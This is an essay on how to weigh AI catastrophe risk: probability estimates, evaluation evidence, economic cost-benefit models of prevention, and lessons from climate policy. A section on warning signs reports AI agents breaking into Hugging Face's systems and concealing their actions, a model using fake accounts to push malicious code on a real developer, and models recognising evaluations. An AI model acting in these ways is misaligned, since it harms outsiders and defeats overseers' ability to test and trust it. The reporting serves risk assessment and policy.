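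Choosing to do nothing also implies an estimate of the danger. If a late response works half the time in the earlier example of acting or waiting, prevention at a cost of 10 is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 2%. The tournament's AI experts, who put the chance at 3%, would act, while the superforecasters, who put it at 0.38%, would wait. If prevention and late action each cost only 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.2% and both groups would act. Unreliable estimates therefore matter a great deal when a measure is expensive, but may not matter at all when it is cheap. This fits fairly well with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that make sense across a range of estimates, though it doesn't rule out restrictions if they are cheap enough.

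Lohn (2026) also thinks officials expect too much from single probabilities in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Lohn accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside them.

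Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk has no baseline like the one used in climate science. Climate scientists can project what happens if nobody tries to cut emissions, and then compare policies with that projection. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building products that people will buy, so it is unclear how much safety work an estimate of 5% assumes. The estimate might fall because governments acted, or because companies did what they would have done anyway.

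### Cowen's demand for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who warned of extinction from AI for formal models, like those in climate science, that other researchers could criticise and improve. This was a fair demand, because a weak step can be easy to miss in a long verbal argument, and researchers have to state every assumption when they build a model.

Economists have since supplied part of what Cowen wanted. Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all have mathematical models of when to adopt or limit a dangerous technology. But these models take the chance of harm as an input, so they show what follows from a given risk and can't be used to estimate it. Acemoglu and Lensman's 20%, for instance, is an illustrative assumption, and so are the probabilities in models of how much to spend on prevention.

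Climate models are also credible because their equations rest on physics and their projections have held up when tested. A formal model of AI catastrophe would have neither advantage at first, and its equations might make a guess look like a measurement. It would come closest to climate models if it also predicted intermediate steps, such as how often AI agents disobey instructions as they become more capable, because researchers could check those predictions before any catastrophe.

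### Irving's reply: the disputes will outlast the decision

Irving says the 50% figure isn't meant to be precise. It reflects several basic, unresolved disagreements about advanced AI, which Irving doesn't expect anyone to resolve before it is too late to change course. Irving thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so they have to act despite the uncertainty and pause AI development now.

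This is partly because all present evidence comes from models that are still worse than humans in important ways. Reed, who interviewed Irving for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June, reports that Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. A method that controls today's models might stop working at that point, and more tests of today's models would not reveal that failure in advance.

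Irving's argument about timing is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their essay that concrete evidence may come too late. But the argument doesn't establish that the risk is 50%. People also disagree about many things that are very unlikely, so an unresolved question doesn't automatically have even odds. The need to act under uncertainty also doesn't settle which action to take, and a pause has uncertain effects of its own. Someone who puts the risk at 3% could accept everything Irving says about timing and still prefer a less drastic measure.

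The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an example of how an informed outsider may react. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes having always worried more about climate change, then finding that the familiar objections to AI risk had answers Gowers had never considered. One such objection was that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers now takes the danger more seriously but remains "far too uncertain" to urge a particular view on others. The evidence roughly supports this position, since it is enough to reject the claim that the risk is negligible but far from enough to estimate a specific probability.

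### The evidence dilemma

The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) says governments face an ongoing problem because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people within days. Researchers then need months to find out how people use it and what goes wrong, and by the time they publish, the company may have replaced the model.

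Climate scientists also had a slow problem, but the physics of the atmosphere was the same in 2020 as in 1990, so each year of measurements added to what they already knew. Findings about an AI model, by contrast, may not apply to its successor. For example, AI was improving quickly while officials had to rely on the February report's judgement that it was not yet capable of loss of control.

Both sides of the dilemma are real. Early rules might require tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing, and companies would have to keep running them. The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence, such as a duty to report accidents or to give outside researchers access to models. These are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because people learn that sooner. The dilemma is most severe for long bans, which give up large benefits if the danger is small and may also slow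 the research that would reveal its size.

### What would count as a warning sign

To prevent a catastrophe, people look for a warning sign, an observable event or measurement that shows the danger before the worst of it arrives. A useful sign is much more likely to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't, and it appears early enough for people to respond. It also helps if people say beforehand what they would count as a warning sign. Otherwise they can interpret any incident to fit what they already believe, by explaining it away if they are sceptical or treating a software fault as proof if they are worried.

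Two events in the summer of 2026 are serious candidates. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that the developer didn't intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this incident, all three were present in a real system.

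The panel draws the modest lesson that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. People did stop the agents, which counts against the idea that any loss of control would be final. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

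The second event took place during a cybersecurity test at AISI, where the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, so ordinary users would have been much less likely to see this behaviour.

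In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI to test whether the model could be excused on the grounds that it thought the developer was part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believes nothing is real.

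Compared with a thought experiment, these incidents are much better evidence that AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them and harm outsiders in the process. They provide little evidence about whether such an agent could overpower everyone who tried to stop it, which is what would make the result a catastrophe rather than a serious accident.

### Why a passed test may mean less than it used to

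Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the institute's tests of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

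A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. The company examined the model's internal workings during automated audits and scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so outsiders can't correct for it.

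In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models without ever flagging a safe one. A pass then reduces the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, a pass reduces the chance only to about 8%. The test and the result look the same in both cases, but in the second a pass gives almost no reassurance, though a failure would still be alarming.

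Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, or by looking for ways to reduce its awareness of being tested and checking whether its behavior changes.

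### Scientific panels for AI

Several people have wanted an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In October 2023 Demis Hassabis proposed starting with a body like the IPCC, followed by an international research centre for AI safety and perhaps eventually an agency that audits AI systems as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Two bodies now do something like the IPCC's work for AI.

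The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content.

The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it together. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the *Preliminary Report*. The panel's remit excludes military AI, one of the areas where states have most reason to compete.

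Neither body works quite like the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The UN doesn't review or approve the AI panel's conclusions, so the panel was able to assess an incident within the same season, while a full IPCC assessment takes five years or more. But no government has endorsed the panel's assessment. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a group of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

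A panel also can't summarise evidence that doesn't exist. The IPCC draws on thousands of studies of a system that anyone may measure, whereas AI companies hold much of the relevant data. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said at the launch that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow. His statement describes a gap in knowledge and doesn't imply that catastrophe is highly probable.

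The panels could still copy the practice that made climate projections credible. They could publish dated predictions about observable outcomes, such as how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or how well monitoring catches them, and say in advance which results would make them more or less worried. Within a few years, governments would have a record to judge the next warning against.

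## Estimating what early action is worth

Nobody knows whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is closer to 1% or 10%, but we can still ask what a given reduction in that chance would be worth and whether a proposed measure costs less. Economists have tested this premise about price mainly by extending the methods that governments already use to judge road-safety and air-pollution rules.

### Jones's formula

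The best-known estimate comes from the economist Charles Jones. He starts with Covid-19, when about 4% of output (GDP) was lost against a mortality risk of about 0.3%. To go beyond this rough benchmark, he uses the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to avoid one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. A regulator applies that value when it makes a million people pay $10 each for a device that will save one of them. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at perhaps 5% to 10% of income a year.

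This would be the right price only if money could buy complete safety. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and prevention, and a single danger of extinction arrives at the end of the period. The best share of income to spend on prevention, s, satisfies:

s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is the ratio of prevention spending to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of prevention does as much good as one more dollar of consumption.

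In the low case, Jones assumes a risk of 1% and supposes that 1% more spending would reduce it by only 0.01% of its value, from 1% to 0.9999%. The formula then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so even fairly ineffective prevention seems to deserve almost 2% of income. But the 0.01 is a guess that Jones defends only as plausible.

The full model replaces this guess with a curve. Half of the 1% risk remains however much people spend, and spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the rest, cutting the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also assumes that the danger is ten years away and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one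 future generation as large as the present one.

In some cases the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. As a rough test, Jones multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The result is 3, and spending nothing is best when the result is below 1. It would fall below 1 if prevention were a fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best amount was zero in about a third and at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and it averaged 8.1% of GDP.

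Jones warns that the analogy with Covid-19 has many limitations. For example, the pandemic was short, and the 4% given up may not have been the right amount. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school, but he said it is far above current spending. Slides from August 2025 list safety research, a slowdown and a switch to narrower AI systems as possible uses of the money, without choosing among them.

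### A problem with the 15.8%

The 15.8% spending rate is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life it is based on. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but people in the model make their sacrifice over a ten-year period. Solving the equation with a value of life of about 120 years' consumption (180, reduced for ageing and discounting) reproduces the 15.8%. In ten-year periods, that value is about 12, which makes the best amount to spend in the baseline case zero.

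With this correction and no other change, prevention becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Those two risks are the medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so someone who trusts the survey can still justify spending very large sums. The low case also shrinks, and its 1.8% comes to about $1,000 per person in total, or about $100 a year over a decade.

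A simpler approach is to calculate how far a programme would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. The table does this for the United States, at $10 million per life and without discounting.

| Spending, every year for ten years | Total cost per person | Fall in risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | $29 | 0.0003 |
| **$100 billion** | $2,900 | 0.03 |
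| **1% of GDP** | $8,500 | 0.09 |
| **8.3% of GDP** | $71,000 | 0.7 |
| **15.8% of GDP** | $134,000 | 1.3 |

To break even, the last two programmes would have to lower the risk by more than the entire 0.5% or 1% for which Jones recommends them. The programme of $100 billion a year looks much better, because it breaks even if it prevents extinction in one case out of 3,400. Jones's slides call that sum straightforward to justify. The requirement seems fairly modest, though nobody has shown that a programme of this size would meet it. At $1 billion a year, the requirement is so small that almost any useful research would meet it.

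### What the Covid-19 losses reveal

The 4% was the cost of responding rather than preventing, and much of it came from private choices. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whom Jones cites, compared neighbouring areas with different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only 7. Most people who stopped going to restaurants were protecting themselves and their families, and they got much of the benefit immediately.

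Paying to prevent an AI catastrophe would be very different, because taxpayers would give up money to reduce a probability that nobody can observe and would never find out whether it had made a difference. The Covid-19 losses show that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a visible danger to themselves, but not that they would vote for similar sacrifices beforehand. Part of the 4% was also damage that people suffered rather than a sacrifice they chose to make, so it doesn't measure what they would pay for prevention.

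In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues calculated that avoiding Covid-19 altogether would have been worth 28% of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. Governments had spent far less than this on preventing pandemics. Calculations based on the value of a statistical life may well show what a government ought to spend, but they are poor predictors of its actual spending.

### Asteroids and the price of preventing extinction

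In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that Covid-19 or road-safety rules are the right benchmark. Neither involves a threat that could kill everyone, and in both cases whoever acts to reduce the risk gets most of the benefit. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 mainly reduced their own risk, and a government that funded a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first.

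Chevalier therefore looks at what the United States spends to prevent asteroid impacts, which could destroy a city or possibly end civilisation. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the nearby objects 140 metres or more across, but gave it little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

The calculation takes four steps:

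1. An impact that causes mass casualties in one area has a chance of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and one that might end civilisation about 1 in 700,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so the yearly chance of an impact that destroys the country or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million.
2. Chevalier guesses that NASA's programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that removes a risk of about 12 in a million.
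3. For 340 million Americans, this means about 4,000 fewer expected deaths.
4. The programme cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, so the United States paid about $0.75 million per life.

The comparable figure from Jones is $7.5 million, because a typical 40-year-old who survives the next ten years will have fewer years left to lose. The United States has valued protection from asteroids at about a tenth of that, according to Chevalier's figures.

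The inference is weaker than it looks, because $0.75 million is what each life cost to save, and Congress might have been willing to pay more. Chevalier assumes constant returns, which means that another $3 billion would have reduced the risk by the same amount again. On that assumption, a government that valued each life at $7.5 million would have kept spending. But if the remaining asteroids are much harder to find or deflect, stopping at $3 billion could be reasonable. Chevalier mentions this possibility, along with continuing monitoring costs, and still thinks that spending is probably low. However, the calculation counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction that Chevalier takes to be permanent, which understates the case for spending more.

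Spending on asteroid defence is low even though the public supports it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they care a great deal but find very small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. The second explanation would apply even more strongly to AI, because nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases.

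The benefits also reach people in other countries, which is the public-good problem that Bostrom described. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people an American programme protects don't pay for it. This doesn't make the programme worth less to Americans, who are the only people Jones's calculation counts, but spending on asteroids suggests that governments do let others pay. Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

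The same thing could happen with AI safety research. Limits on AI development might fare even worse, because other countries could respond to American limits by developing AI faster. Planetary defence doesn't have this problem, because no country has a comparable reason to make an asteroid impact more likely. When Chevalier wrote, Congress and the president had kept planetary defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. Prevention can be worth its price and still go unfunded, so the case for it needs separate premises about whether it is worth the money and whether it is politically feasible.

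### Leaving out distant generations

Some advocates of prevention argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would stop a vast number of future people from living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on this argument, because many voters reject it and anyone who accepted it fully would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention.

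They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. On that basis, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

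Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

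Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Their use of the value of life is also easier to defend than Jones's, because researchers derive that value from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, such as the extra pay people accept for a dangerous job. The package would lower each American's risk by about 5 in 10,000, which is much closer to those small risks than Jones's 1%.

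The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They don't derive this figure from the effects of the individual measures, though it may be right. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would still be worth the money if it were only a little over half as effective as they claim.

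More than 90% of the package's itemised cost of about $320 billion goes to defences against biological threats, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. The AI spending can still pass a cost-benefit test on its own, because at the same values $10 billion breaks even if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. That is a strong argument for funding research, but the package doesn't include a pause in AI development, so the calculation doesn't establish that a pause would be worth its cost.

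On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. The leak that Chevalier describes would then be a reason for other governments to contribute.

### The benefits lost by stopping

If prevention means stopping AI, an estimate of its value should subtract the benefits AI would have provided. Gans, commenting on the papers by Jones and Chevalier, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. This overstates the case, since research and safety tests may also help.

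In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become.

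| γ | Largest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists usually consider values of γ above 1 more realistic, and people with such preferences should be cautious about risking their lives to become richer. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1% when γ is 2. Longer lives would raise it much more. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. People would then be trading one risk of death for another, so the gain doesn't fade as they get richer. Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early relies on the same effect.

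These limits apply to a choice between having AI now and never having it. Jones points out that delaying AI until the risk is lower may be best. A five-year pause would give up only five years of benefits, so it could be worthwhile at risks far below the ones in the table if people used the time to make AI safer. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of everyone dying is worse, and they would accept less risk.

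Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, derive a much stricter limit. They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year under human control with one in which AI takes over the important decisions. If the AI's goals match human welfare, growth rises to 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. With their preferred inputs, which include γ = 1.5, people should accept the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% when γ is 1 and about 0.001% when γ is 2.

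The range is so wide partly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They express consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put the minimum at one dollar a year. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's figure is 6, based on the official $10 million value of a statistical life. Anyone who accepts that value should therefore consider the 0.28% limit far too strict.

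When γ is 1, the implied value of a year of life is about 11 times a year's consumption, which is much closer to Jones's figure. For this case, Growiec and Prettner calculate that removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This is less absurd than it sounds because consumption would be growing by 30% a year. Giving up seven-eighths of it would put people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, so the result amounts to accepting a seven-year delay to remove a 10% risk.

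Growiec and Prettner also consider a 1% chance of immediate extinction combined with a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. Removing both risks would be worth about 25% of consumption a year, or roughly one year's delay. These figures are for removing the danger completely, and a delay that only halved the risk would be worth less.

### When very unlikely disasters dominate

All these calculations require a rough estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some threats, the result depends almost entirely on disasters so unlikely that nobody can estimate their probability.

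Suppose a loss of 1 has a 10% chance of happening, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 20 times less likely. The expected losses are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2, so ignoring the most extreme cases causes only a small error. If each tenfold increase instead makes the loss only five times less likely, the expected losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. An analyst who leaves out the rarest disasters then misses nearly all of the expected loss. Economists say this second distribution has a "fat tail".

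Weitzman thought climate change had a fat tail because nobody has observed a planet warming that far and that fast, so past data can't rule out extreme outcomes. From 22 studies, he inferred about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause more than 7°C of warming. After allowing for gas released from thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". For people who dislike risk, such a tail can make the expected loss infinite. To get a usable answer, Weitzman had to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and the answer then depended heavily on that value.

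Nordhaus (2010) replied that the result holds only "under limited conditions" on the kind of uncertainty and on how strongly people dislike risk. The condition on risk is demanding because it requires well-being to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. People would then give up nearly everything they own to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it all, and the spending on asteroids shows that nobody behaves that way. Better evidence can also make a tail thinner. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of eventual warming.

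Weitzman's argument applies less directly to human extinction than it first seems to, because the loss has a maximum if only people alive today count. For the United States, that maximum is 340 million lives at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of that loss is worth about $3.4 billion, which would pay for a research programme but not for a ban on AI. Anyone who argues that even the smallest chance of extinction justifies any cost must therefore be counting future generations without limit, an argument Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to use.

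### Several catastrophes and one income

If a single unlikely disaster could justify almost any expense, so could several, and nobody could pay to prevent them all. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved in 2015 that this problem also arises in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where it is sometimes better not to prevent a catastrophe even though preventing it, considered alone, would be worth more than it costs.

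In a hypothetical case, two threats would each permanently reduce consumption. People would give up 21% of their consumption forever to prevent either one, and preventing either one costs 20%, so each project is worth doing on its own. But under Martin and Pindyck's formula, with a γ of 2, preventing both is worth only about 35% of consumption, because people who have already given up a fifth of their consumption feel the next sacrifice more. The two projects together cost 36%, since the second takes 20% of the remaining 80%. Preventing both would therefore leave people slightly worse off than preventing neither, and they would do best to prevent only one.

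The effect almost disappears when the projects are cheap. If each is worth 2.1% of consumption and costs 2%, preventing both is worth 4.1% and costs just under 4%, so people should do both. A government can therefore judge a $1 billion research programme on its own merits, but for a plan that would take 10% or 15% of national income, it would also have to consider how much money would be left for preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

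## Using the record of climate policy

A preventive measure may never happen even if it is worth the cost. The premise about politics is that someone can and will carry out prevention, and climate change has tested that premise for longer than any other threat. Hassabis cited the delay on climate as a reason to hurry on AI, but the delay is also some of the best evidence on whether governments can act quickly.

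### From the first warnings to 2026

In 1979 scientists held the first World Climate Conference in Geneva, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The central estimate is still 3°C. In June 1988 James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure the warming was not a natural fluctuation. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later that year.

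In 1992 governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The convention includes the precautionary principle, which says they should not wait for certainty before acting, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits, though only for developed countries and those moving from communism to a market economy. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, because each one chooses its own target. Its parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

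People released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for this year, about two-thirds more. That is 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that this is a record. At that rate, people will use up the remaining allowance for limiting warming to 1.5°C in less than four years.

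From January to September 2026, the planet was about 1.47°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). The European Union's climate service puts the chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did, at more than 99% (潘 (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*). The Paris target concerns the long-term average, so one or two years above 1.5°C don't break it, but they show how little room is left.

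Climate policy has still had some success. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and by 2025 it expected 2.8°C under existing policies. This partial success matters a lot because every tenth of a degree avoided reduces the harm, whereas a measure against human extinction that arrives too late would bring no such partial benefit.

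### What the delay cost

The economist William Nordhaus developed DICE, a simple model of the climate and the world economy. Researchers have used it to replay history from 1970 with different starting dates for emissions cuts. Each run allows no cuts before a chosen year, such as 1980 or 2020, and from then on the model calculates the cheapest way to keep warming below a limit. The researchers repeated this with a thousand combinations of assumptions about the price of clean energy, the sensitivity of the climate and the weight people give to the future.

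If climate policy had started in 1980, emissions could have kept growing by 6% a decade until 2020 under a 2°C limit, and the cost would have taken 50 years to reach 3% of world output. With a 2020 start, emissions have to fall by about 30% a decade, and the cost reaches 3% of output within five years. Yet the total cost, discounted for time, is only about 20% higher, because waiting also means spending nothing for 40 years. For a 1.5°C limit, the same delay doubles the total. By 2020, each further year of waiting added about $0.6 trillion to the cost of staying below 2°C and more than $5 trillion to the cost of staying below 1.5°C.

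So the cost of delay depends heavily on how close people are to a limit they refuse to cross. When the researchers removed the limit and used the model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, the starting date hardly affected the temperature in a typical run. Each year of delay then added about $0.6 trillion of future damage (range $0.1 trillion to $1.6 trillion).

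These figures probably understate what an early start would have achieved. In DICE, clean energy gets cheaper at a fixed rate whatever anyone does, but solar panels became cheap largely because people bought them and manufacturers learned to make them better. On the other hand, the model assumes that people in 1980 would have wanted a 2°C limit and would have acted together.

Advocates of early action on AI can't conclude from this that waiting is always ruinous. For AI, the relevant limit would be the level of capability at which people lose control, and nobody knows what that level is. A few years of delay might do little harm if that level is far off, just as delay in the 1980s did little harm to the 2°C target, but might make prevention impossible if it is close.

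### Whose effort decides the outcome

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. If each of 50 equal countries can spend $1 billion to prevent $10 billion of damage worldwide, a country that acts alone gets $0.2 billion of the benefit and has a net loss of $0.8 billion. If all 50 act, each pays $1 billion and gets $10 billion of benefit. Every government would therefore like the others to act but has a reason not to act itself.

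In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett shows that global problems differ in whose effort determines the outcome. Cutting emissions depends on everyone's combined effort, so each contribution helps a little and none is decisive. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, because one country with a good enough rocket can save the rest. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort. Health workers ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977 by stopping it in Somalia, the last country to have it. If they had failed there, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating.

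AI's place in this scheme is disputed and depends on the danger. If any sufficiently advanced system could escape control and kill people everywhere, the least careful developer matters most. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 5% chance. The total risk is about 5.9%. Eliminating the risk from all nine careful developers would lower the total only to 5%, while halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to 3.4%. An agreement that left out the careless developer would therefore do little to reduce the total risk. If all ten were equally careless, each would account for about a tenth of the risk, and the problem would be more like emissions.

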